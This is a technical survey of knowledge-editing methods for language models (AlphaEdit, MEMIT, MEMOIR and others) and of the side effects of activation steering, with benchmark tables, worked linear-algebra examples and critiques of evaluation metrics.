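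Real models come close to that last case. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that such keys usually span the whole space, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as empty if the keys have only small components along it (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ below 0.01), which makes its guarantee only approximate. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the changes to the protected outputs kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

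AlphaEdit nevertheless did much better than older methods in Fang and colleagues' tests. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time, using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts:

| Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

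Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and generalization is the same share measured on paraphrased prompts. Specificity, also called locality, is measured on prompts about similar subjects that share the old answer. It is the share of these prompts for which the old answer is still more probable than the new one. A model that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50% on all three measures. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT had therefore lost nearly all ability to tell similar subjects from edited ones. AlphaEdit was designed to protect this ability and kept much more of it, but its specificity still fell by over 21 points.

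### What happens as edits accumulate

A second edit can damage the first. Suppose the engineer now adds a value $s$ to the output for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The output for the first fact, at $(1, 0)$, shifts by $0.6s$. After thousands of edits, each fact's output has shifted thousands of times.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) observed this in GPT-J when facts were edited one at a time. The score on neighboring facts fell continuously with both ROME and MEMIT. ROME inserted every new fact until the model broke down, and a single edit could trigger the breakdown. MEMIT inserted facts less reliably, but the model forgot far fewer of the earlier ones.

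AlphaEdit postpones the breakdown. Fang and colleagues reported no loss on six tests of general language ability after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, while the older methods were approaching zero after 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the CounterFact scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. Each cell gives efficacy, then specificity:

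| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3%, 69.0% | 49.0%, 49.5% | 69.4%, 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5%, 66.5% | 48.2%, 46.7% | 47.5%, 44.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5%, 66.1% | 49.2%, 51.3% | 48.5%, 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 99.8%, 75.7% | 48.3%, 51.4% | 97.8%, 62.2% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than guessing. GPT-J then recovered after 5,000 more, which is strange because it's hard to see how further edits would bring back facts the model had lost. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation.

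General ability also declined. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Some damage may start much earlier. Suresh and Hariharan's edited models often wrote incoherent text, although their probability scores matched the original paper's. The researchers found a likely bug in the text-generation code. Working around it improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The researchers couldn't determine whether the edits or a remaining bug was responsible.

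How well the method works also depends on the architecture. With 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.8% efficacy and lost only 4 points of specificity, but Gemma-2-2B reached just 45% efficacy. Gemma normalizes each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescales the edit. AlphaEdit's apparent failure on Phi-3 is hard to interpret because the unedited model was already close to 50% on these comparisons.

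### Why long sequences fail

Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) propose two causes in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*: the few weights an editor changes can hold only a limited number of new facts, and each change interferes with what the model already does.

*BetaEdit* gives a more exact account of the interference. Return to the two-neuron layer, and suppose that the edits at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ both have to add $(0, 1)$. Made independently, the two updates multiply that value by

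$$(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8),$$

a vector of length 1.79. If the second update instead has to leave the first key alone, it uses $(0, 1.25)$, and the total is $(1, 1.25)$, with a length of 1.60. The second update is larger by itself, but the two no longer pile up in the same direction.

Liu, Liu and Li prove that protecting past edits reduces the total change to the weights, provided that the edits don't cancel each other. This helps explain why protecting past edits also preserves general ability, which is surprising because nothing in the extra term refers to general ability. Other methods, such as doubling $\lambda$ or protecting randomly chosen keys instead of past ones, also limited the total change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

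Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found a related mechanism in the editors that keep working through the most edits. These editors compute each update from gradients, which they first rescale using the gradients' running mean and spread across all edits so far. Performance collapsed without the rescaling. With it, the editor did better on the second half of a sequence of 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct if it had also made the first half. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the running statistics becoming more accurate with every batch. They prove that accurate statistics keep the updates small and nearly orthogonal, though the proof assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts less and less as editing continues.

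Strict protection has a cost of its own. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect past edits with a null space that shrinks as the sequence grows. If each edit uses one key, then in the worst case a layer with $n$ neurons has $n - t$ free dimensions left after $t$ edits. They use only a soft penalty for the knowledge from pretraining, because a hard one such as AlphaEdit's would leave too little room. They also choose where to edit by cost. Inserting a missing value $r$ at key $k$ disturbs the old keys by at least

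$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

If $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, an edit at $(1, 0)$ has four times the side effect of the same edit at $(0, 1)$, because ordinary text uses the first neuron more. *ManiEdit* therefore edits long passages at tokens with unusual keys. After 500 passages, the model stayed within 1–2% of its original score on most of six general tasks, while models edited with every competing method had collapsed within 100 to 200. Far more edits have been made with single facts, so passages seem to be much harder.

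### The best results for long sequences

Several methods now keep working beyond 5,000 edits, some by storing new facts separately from the original weights. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares four methods on Llama 3 after 15,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Reliability is success on the edited questions, and all scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
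|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

GRACE stores each edit in a separate codebook and uses it when a new input is close enough to a stored one. This works almost perfectly on the edited questions and unrelated ones, but it misses most paraphrases. A method can therefore have excellent locality because its edits rarely apply beyond the edited questions. MEMOIR better balances handling paraphrases with leaving unrelated questions unchanged. Wan and colleagues also separate the new facts from the old. For each question, one network classifies whether it concerns an edited fact, and another generates the weights of a single extra neuron to answer it. If the question is classified as unrelated, the extra weights are zero.

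Other recent work still edits the model's own weights. *BetaEdit* restores a penalty that AlphaEdit dropped, the one on old facts, and keeps working after 10,000 edits, when most competing methods have an efficacy near zero. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that after 20,000 ZsRE edits, Llama-3-8B scored about as well as the unedited model on six general language tasks.

*EngramEdit* (2026) edits a model that has a built-in memory, with entries looked up by short sequences of words. It changes only selected entries and penalizes large changes to those that many texts use. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its original average score on six general tasks, though it lost more on one of them, a test of recognizing paraphrases. These results show that general collapse is avoidable at this scale, although averages over six tasks can hide damage elsewhere.

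### Natural questions and free answers

On CounterFact, an edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. A method can therefore score 99% efficacy when the model gives the new answer less often than that. Other tests supply the correct beginning of the answer and check whether the model continues it correctly, which makes long answers much easier to get right. In ordinary use, the model has to write the whole answer by itself and then stop.

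*EtCon* (2025) evaluates sequences of edits under these more realistic conditions. Its method first makes a localized edit, then uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers so that the model uses the new fact. On QAEdit (2025), a benchmark of natural questions, EtCon's average score across the standard measures was 56.8% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 55.7% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The next best method scored 21.1% and 32.5%, respectively. EtCon's locality was only 24–34% across the paper's benchmarks, so even its edits were far from surgical.

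### Consequences of an edited fact

If a country gets a new president, the president's spouse changes too. Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test whether edits carry through to such consequences. MQuAKE uses questions that require several facts in a row, such as "Who is married to the president?" The editing methods of that time often changed the fact without changing what followed from it. Hase and colleagues later found the same problem in their artificial world.

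The simplest consequence is that editing a fact does not edit its reverse. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits. Their keys do not overlap, because the first edit uses the key at "Cook", and a question about Apple's chief executive never produces that key.

Masked diffusion models, which read in both directions, allow a partial remedy. Guo, Mao and Guo found that these models mix the wording of the question into the subject's representation in the first layer, so each phrasing produces a different key. Their method therefore fits each edit to many partly hidden versions of the sentence, some with the subject hidden instead of the object. Correct answers to reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in the model LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editors for ordinary models gain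 less than three points on these questions. Natural questions remained difficult. On QAEdit, 32.5% of LLaDA's previously wrong free-form answers and 44.6% of Dream's became at least partly correct.

A different approach is to teach the model new facts through text. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds the facts in stories and trains the model to reason with them. The stories helped on every dataset tested. When Qwen3 learned MQuAKE's facts in five successive batches, its performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, and its MMLU score didn't fall.

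*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies AlphaEdit alongside synthetic document finetuning. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes news articles, textbooks and other documents that all assume the new fact is true, and the target model trains on them. These documents can convey a fact with many connected parts, whereas AlphaEdit replaces one object with another in a single sentence. But without precautions such as a tag at the start of every document, the trained model also mentions the new fact in answers to questions about other topics. A locality test on unrelated facts might miss this side effect.

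### Edits in other languages

An edited model should also give the new answer when the prompt is translated. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in five languages for their paper *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, efficacy was 97% in English and 90% in German, but 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

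The measured $\alpha$ between the English key and its translation peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. Thus $\alpha$ describes transfer to translations as well as leakage to unrelated facts, and these values are far too low for transfer.

Raising $\alpha$ wouldn't be enough. Suppose a Hindi prompt needs the change $r_2$ to produce the new answer. The English edit supplies $\alpha r_1$, which leaves a gap of

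$$r_2 - \alpha r_1.$$

Verma and colleagues found that much of $r_2$ is orthogonal to $r_1$, so no value of $\alpha$ can close the gap. When they trained the model to align its representations across languages, $\alpha$ rose substantially, but the edits transferred only somewhat better and the model got worse at other tasks.

Editing many facts together adds interference. With MEMIT, a Hindi or Urdu prompt received 8 to 20 times as much signal from other facts in the batch as from its own translation, and a German prompt received 4 to 5 times as much. An engineer who checks protected behaviors only in English could miss this interference.

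### When locality metrics mislead

Locality tests usually compare the edited model's answers with reference answers instead of with the unedited model's answers. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and had another model judge the replies. Only about 33% agreed with the reference answers. For the other 67%, the test checks whether the edit preserved an answer that the unedited model didn't give.

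The model agreed with the reference answer on 33% of questions, but only 0.5% of those answers matched it word for word. A looser metric has the model predict each token of the reference answer from the words before it, and measures the share it gets right. The model scored 40.6% on the questions where it agreed with the reference and 37.6% on those where it didn't. The scores are close because the earlier words help the model guess the later ones. After "Massachusetts", for example, it can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing where the person in the question works.

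Their remedy is to compare the model with itself. Let $p$ be the unedited model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to an unrelated question, and $p'$ the edited model's. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p') = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}.$$

The other is easier to read. If $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the sets of the $k$ most probable tokens before and after the edit, the overlap is

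$$\frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}.$$

If four of the five most probable tokens are the same, for example, the top-5 overlap is 80%.

To test which metrics reflect actual changes, Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and weakened the protection of old facts by a factor of 10,000. The standard specificity score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of unrelated questions whose most probable first token stayed the same fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

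The choice of metric can also reverse which editing method appears to preserve more of a model's knowledge. On ZsRE, the token-matching score was 38.6% for the unedited model, 43.3% after MEMIT and 45.3% after AlphaEdit, which would imply that both edited models preserved the original's knowledge better than the original itself. By the new measure, MEMIT did better than AlphaEdit: the most probable first token stayed the same on 46.0% of questions after MEMIT and 32.6% after AlphaEdit. The new metrics also ranked ten editing methods more consistently across the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the old metrics.

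These experiments inserted all the facts in one batch, so they don't show which method is better for a long sequence of edits. The new measures cover only the first token of a reply, and they count harmless changes. A model that begins its reply with "The" instead of "Hugo" may still give the same answer. The measures show how far the model has drifted, but an engineer also needs to know whether any protected behavior has changed more than its tolerance allows. Wan and colleagues come closer to this by measuring the share of unrelated questions that get the same answer before and after editing.

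### Random edits as a control

Almost any change to the weights will alter some replies, so comparing replies before and after an edit can't show which changes are due to the edit's content. To find out, an engineer can compare the edit's effects with those of a random edit of the same size in the same place.

Koltcov and colleagues compared random edits with the edits that made a small mathematical model write its solutions in the reference notation. One of their edits changed 98,304 weights in layers 15 and 19 and raised the BLEU score on second-order equations from 0.461 to 0.590. Three random edits to the same number of weights in those layers gave scores between 0.463 and 0.468, and changing exactly the same columns in a random direction gave 0.457. The improvement therefore came from the direction of the edit, since its size and location alone had almost no effect.

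The random-edit control is just as useful for judging side effects. The original model solved 88% of 50 second-order equations, the three edited versions solved 80–84%, and the randomly edited versions solved 82–90%. With only 50 problems, each counts for two percentage points, so most of the apparent loss is no larger than what an arbitrary change of this size produces.

The earlier repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B's endless loops had no such control, so, as Koltcov and colleagues point out, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the particular edit and how much from disturbing those weights at all. The missing control matters more for loops than for notation, because a random disturbance might stop a model from looping but is very unlikely to teach it a particular way of writing exponents.

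For a fact edit, a suitable control would keep the key $k_*$ and replace the missing value $r$ with a random vector of the same length. The leak would then reach the same prompts with the same strength $\alpha(k)$, but without the new fact. If both edits damaged neighboring facts equally, the damage would come from the overlap between keys, and choosing a better value would not prevent it.

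## Side effects of steering activations

A steering vector, like an edit to a stored fact, can change behaviors that an engineer wants to protect, and the usual way of building one doesn't account for those behaviors.

### Building the vector

Ong and colleagues used the standard recipe, a difference of means, for each of the 67 behaviors in their study. It needs about 50 pairs of prompts per behavior. In each pair, the prompt $x^+$ expresses the behavior and the prompt $x^-$ suppresses it. Let $h(x)$ be the residual stream in a chosen layer at the prompt's last token. The vector is the average difference over the $N$ pairs, scaled to length 1:

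$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big[h(x_p^+) - h(x_p^-)\big], \qquad v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}.$$

To steer the model, they changed the stream in that layer, at every token, to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v.$$

Here $\bar n$ is the typical length of the stream in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the added vector is 2% as long as a typical activation. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the behavior.

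Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, such as topic, but keeps any that recur, such as a tendency to invite longer answers.

### Layer and strength

Ong and colleagues looked for the layers where steering reliably changed the target behavior, then chose one near the middle of that range: layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, 22 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering at later layers can work much less well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma-2 models toward 500 concepts. They gave each reply a single score from 0 to 2 that combined how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.18 at layer 20 in the model with 2 billion weights, and 0.32 at layer 20 and 0.16 at layer 31 in the model with 9 billion.

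Stronger steering made replies less relevant to the request with every method whose strength Wu and colleagues varied. In the later layers, it generally also made the replies express more of the target concept. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose at first and then fell, so increasing the strength beyond a certain point reduced both relevance and expression of the concept.

The usable steering strength varies greatly between models. Ong and colleagues measured how strongly they could apply each vector before any sampled reply degenerated, for example by repeating itself. The limit on $\alpha$, the length of the push as a fraction of a typical activation's length, was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behavior, and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B.

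Some methods don't carry over to new models at any setting. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models with two kinds of vector that condense worked examples of a task. They tried every layer, but many models showed no improvement and some got worse.

### Sixty-seven behaviors in three models

Most tests of steering check a few side effects that the researchers picked in advance. Ong and colleagues instead measured how each steering vector affected all 67 behaviors in each of their three models. They tested each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, which included vague requests, broken code, complaints from angry customers, and creative writing tasks. They generated four replies per prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 replies per model, and the judge (Gemma-4-31B) scored every reply on every behavior.

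For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to a behavior's scores against steering strength. They averaged the slopes across prompts and multiplied the average by the width of the vector's strength range. This gives the total change in the behavior between the strongest push in one direction and the strongest in the other.

A steering vector counted only if it moved the behavior it targeted in the right direction. On Gemma-3-4B, no vector did this for 15 behaviors, including keeping to length limits and other constraints the user states.

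| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects over half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control was small, but the gap is so wide that the side effects must depend on the direction of the push, not just its size.

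A typical vector moved about 11 other behaviors by more than 0.20 on Gemma-3-4B, and about 16 by more than 0.25 on each of the other models. These thresholds are the median sizes of the significant side effects. Vectors differed widely in how many other behaviors they affected. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

These counts may be too low because the researchers averaged signed slopes, so opposite changes on different prompts cancel out. The exact effect sizes also depend on the judge. A model from another company ranked a sample of the replies almost the same way as the judge (correlation 0.93), but a human rater's ranking met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviors. The general pattern is more reliable than any single entry. When the researchers rebuilt the tables from two separate halves of the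 prompts, the two versions had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86.

### Opposite effects within a pair

On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half, at least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves, so the reversals were not due to a few prompts.

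Engineers often try to anticipate side effects by measuring the cosine similarity of two steering vectors. But any measure of similarity gives the same answer in either order:

$$\mathrm{sim}(v_A, v_B) = \mathrm{sim}(v_B, v_A).$$

It therefore must predict the same effect for steering A on B as for steering B on A. When the two effects have opposite signs, one of the predictions must be wrong.

The asymmetry is less mysterious if each behavior has a readout that differs from its steering vector. In the linear case, steering A changes B by $r_B \cdot v_A$, and steering B changes A by $r_A \cdot v_B$. These products involve different vectors, so nothing forces them to agree. Suppose that

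$$v_A = (1, 0), \quad v_B = (0, 1), \quad r_A = (1, -0.5), \quad r_B = (0.5, 1).$$

| Steer along | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| $v_A$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $v_B$ | −0.5 | 1 |

Each steering vector raises its own behavior by 1. Steering A also raises B, while steering B lowers A. These side effects occur even though the cosine of the two vectors is 0, which an engineer might take to mean that there are none.

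A similarity measure gives the same value in both directions, so it must get one sign wrong whenever two steering vectors affect each other with opposite signs. It could still get up to about 90% of the signs right among mutually coupled pairs, but in practice similarity predicted the effects much less well. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in held-out cross-effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. The best refinement also differed between models, so an engineer would have to measure the side effects before choosing one. Steering toward a harmless target can also weaken a model's safety behavior, and low similarity to the model's refusal direction was no evidence that a vector was safe.

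### Forecasting without steering

If side effects depend on steering vectors and readouts together, an engineer could forecast them by estimating the readouts. Ong and colleagues did this with between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies per model, all unsteered. They recorded the activations in the steering layer and in another layer four or five layers later. For each behavior $j$, they trained a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the judge's score from the later activations. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. Their forecast for the effect of steering behavior $i$ on behavior $j$ is

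$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (Wv_i).$$

$W$ estimates the push after it has passed through the layers in between, and the probe estimates how much the result changes behavior $j$.

Ong and colleagues then took the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects and checked whether the behavior rose or fell as predicted. The predictions were right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common outcome. Cosine similarity did nearly as well on the cases it flagged, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant in any model.

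The forecast has two clearer advantages over cosine similarity. It covers behaviors that have no working steering vector, where cosine similarity can't be computed. It is also better at ranking all of a new vector's side effects, from the largest decrease to the largest increase. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine similarity. Given the measurement noise, the correlation could have reached 0.83–0.91, so most of the ranking remained unexplained.

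The forecast is not reliable enough for deciding what to test. The 10% of cases it flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects, although it got the sign right for at least 90% of those it caught. A behavior's general sensitivity to steering was a better guide to the size of a side effect. The identity of the affected behavior explained 34–49% of the variance in size, while the identity of the steered behavior explained 5–15%. But an engineer can only learn which behaviors are sensitive by steering the model many times.

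Most of the forecast's error came from the probes. When the researchers steered the models and applied the probes to the real change in activations, the rank correlation improved noticeably in only one of the three models. When they replaced the probes with readouts fitted to the measured side effects of other steering vectors, the correlation reached 0.65–0.70. A direction that identifies a behavior in ordinary text therefore only roughly indicates the direction that changes it.

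### What the shared axis means

Many of the side effects fall along a single axis, from elaborate to terse, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in each table. Vectors that push toward the elaborate end increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduce minimal answers and punchy writing.

Ong and colleagues also estimated how many patterns each table contains in effect. If pattern $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the variance, the effective number is

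$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2},$$

which is 1 if a single pattern accounts for everything and 5 if five patterns contribute equally. After they put all the behaviors on the same scale, the tables had an effective number of 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after random shuffling.

If effects add, one well-chosen correction along the shared axis could offset much of the damage from many different vectors. But roughly fifty vectors then provide only about five strong, independent ways to change the model, which is far too few to change one behavior while keeping dozens of others fixed.

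The shared axis has at least three possible explanations. The judge might be scoring the same quality under many names. The behaviors might not be distinct enough to vary separately. Or the steering vectors might be fat-handed, meaning that each one pushes toward elaboration as well as the intended behavior.

The study's controls provide their clearest evidence against overlap in the judge's scores. On unsteered replies, the strongest common factor in the scores accounted for only 9–10% of the variance, and the effective number of patterns was about 30, so the judge can tell the behaviors apart in ordinary text. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the axis either, because the axis accounted for more of the variance (71–76%) after the researchers adjusted every score for the length of the reply. The judge might still fail to distinguish the behaviors in unusual, heavily steered text,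 which these controls would not detect.

Some behaviors, such as minimal answers and initiative, exclude each other by definition. As another control, Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviors that almost never scored high together in unsteered replies. These pairs made up 12–17% of the significant side effects, but almost exactly the same share of all pairs, so incompatible definitions can't be the main reason for the side effects. Behaviors can still depend on each other in weaker ways, such as when a short answer leaves less room for examples.

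A vector's position on the shared axis correlated at 0.93–0.94 with how much it lengthened the replies, which is evidence that the vectors are fat-handed. Some individual side effects also seem to come more from the vector than from the behavior. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point rise in initiative when the researchers steered toward explaining policies clearly. A model can explain clearly why it is declining a request without volunteering next steps, so the prompts used to build that vector may have invited fuller answers in general.

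But the correlation with length would also appear if the behaviors themselves required longer replies. Cho and colleagues' experiment with prompts suggests that some of the coupling doesn't come from steering vectors, since asking a model to be concise also made it seem less expert. A direct test would be to build each vector from prompts that invite equally elaborate answers, then steer again. If the side effects shrank but the target behavior still changed, the original vector was fat-handed. If the target behavior also stopped changing, it depended on elaboration. The study's controls don't include this test, so they leave both explanations open, and each is probably true for some behaviors.

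Even removing the shared axis would not be enough to prevent side effects, because for 43–50% of the significant ones, most of the change lay outside that axis. In the Gemma models, this was especially true of side effects on safety-related behaviors.

### Avoiding costly directions

One way to make a push less fat-handed is to choose, among all the pushes that move the target far enough, the one that disturbs the rest of the activation least. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* does this with a method called COAST. Let $h$ be the original activation and $d$ the target direction, both scaled to length 1. COAST looks for a new activation $x$ that has a chosen alignment $a$ with the target and minimizes a weighted measure of everything that changed:

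$$\min_x\ (x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x\rVert = 1,\ \ d\cdot x = a.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$ over ordinary text, so it penalizes movement more in directions where ordinary text produces large activations. The matrix $C$ has the same role for keys in ROME. Because $x$ has the same length as $h$, the method rotates the activation instead of adding to it.

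As a three-dimensional example of the weighting, let $d = (1, 0, 0)$, $h = (0, 0.71, 0.71)$ and $a = 0.6$, and let $\Sigma$ be diagonal with entries 1, 9 and 1. A change in the second direction is then penalized nine times as heavily as an equal change in the third. Rotating $h$ straight toward $d$ gives $(0.6, 0.57, 0.57)$, which shrinks the second and third numbers equally. COAST gives about $(0.6, 0.66, 0.45)$, which changes the second number less and the third more. This reduces the penalty on those two changes from 0.20 to about 0.085. If all directions were weighted equally, COAST would give the same result as plain rotation.

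On four models, COAST preserved accuracy on general tasks much better than vector addition, with an advantage of up to 20% at the same success rate on the target. But it performed almost the same as plain rotation. Averaged over all strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in any model, and their success rates on the target by about 2 points. Most of the gain over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which plain rotation also does.

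The weighting may help so little because it isn't specific to any behavior. Like MEMIT's penalty on old facts, $\Sigma$ mostly protects what the model uses often. An engineer who wants to protect a rarely used behavior would have to give its directions extra weight, which the method allows but the experiments didn't include.

### Steering only selected attention heads

Another approach limits where the push enters the network. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose attention heads by their effect on whole replies instead of single tokens. To find heads that control whether a model writes in verse, for example, they start with a prompt that asks for prose and another that asks for verse, and record the model's reply to each. They then run the prose prompt, patch in one head's output from the verse prompt, and calculate

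$$\mathrm{IE} = \log P(\text{verse reply}) - \log P(\text{prose reply}).$$

A head with a high score makes the verse reply more likely relative to the prose reply. The researchers rank all the heads by this score and steer only the top few percent.

They compared this ranking with choosing heads at random and with choosing heads whose activations best predicted the behavior. A reply counted as a success only if a judge gave it the top rating for the target behavior, relevance and fluency. The table shows average success with difference-of-means vectors over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads:

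| Task | Model | Patching | Prediction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | Qwen-14B | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| | OLMo-13B | 70% | 64% | 53% |
| | SOLAR-10.7B | 79% | 71% | 60% |
| Verse | Qwen-14B | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| | OLMo-13B | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| | SOLAR-10.7B | 46% | 15% | 13% |

The averages are low partly because they include many poor settings. The best settings reached 100% success on the sycophancy task using 1–6% of the heads, and 94–96% on the verse task using 8–9%.

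The choice of heads clearly mattered for verse but much less for sycophancy, where steering a random 3% of the heads could also reach 100% success. The prompts used to build the sycophancy vector also make that result doubtful. In each pair, a user shares a haiku, says either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. A sycophantic model is harsher when the user hates the poem, so the vector contains the difference between replying to a user who likes a poem and replying to one who dislikes it. Adding it made the model more critical, but perhaps only by making it respond as though the user had disliked the poem, which would leave its tendency to agree with users intact. On a different test, in which experts stated opinions, success was only 10–30%. On new writing prompts, success with verse varied from 20% to 80%, depending on the model.

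Steering fewer heads didn't reduce side effects. The methods that found the smallest sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Steering strength may be the reason, since a strong change to a few heads still enters the shared residual stream. The best settings for small sets multiplied the steering vector by 6 to 10, whereas steering every head at a multiple of 1 often worked as well on the original prompts, with little loss on MMLU. However, steering every head sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant.

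Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that choosing heads may matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several behaviors at once. Controlling several behaviors would bring the method closer to surgical editing, which also requires protected behaviors to stay within their tolerances.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer who wants to change a model's behavior can also write a prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. Wu and colleagues compared these options using the harmonic mean of the three scores, for the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency:

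$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a reply with a zero on any of the three gets 0. A method therefore can't do well by filling replies with the concept and ignoring the question. These are the averages across two layers in each of two models:

| Method | Overall score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.62 |
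| ReFT-r1, a learned steering vector | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 |

Prompting worked far better than difference-of-means steering. Single features from sparse autoencoders did even worse, so the problem was not limited to the unpredictable coffee features in Llama 3.1. The gap between ReFT-r1 and difference of means shows that results depend heavily on how an engineer builds the vector. ReFT-r1 trains the vector to raise the probability of replies that express the concept, while difference of means only measures how activations differ.

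However, the benchmark may favor prompting. Its concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues note that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss higher-level ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticizes the concepts as often too fine-grained. A model can easily follow a prompt to mention a certain subject, but a habit such as volunteering next steps may be harder to control with a prompt.

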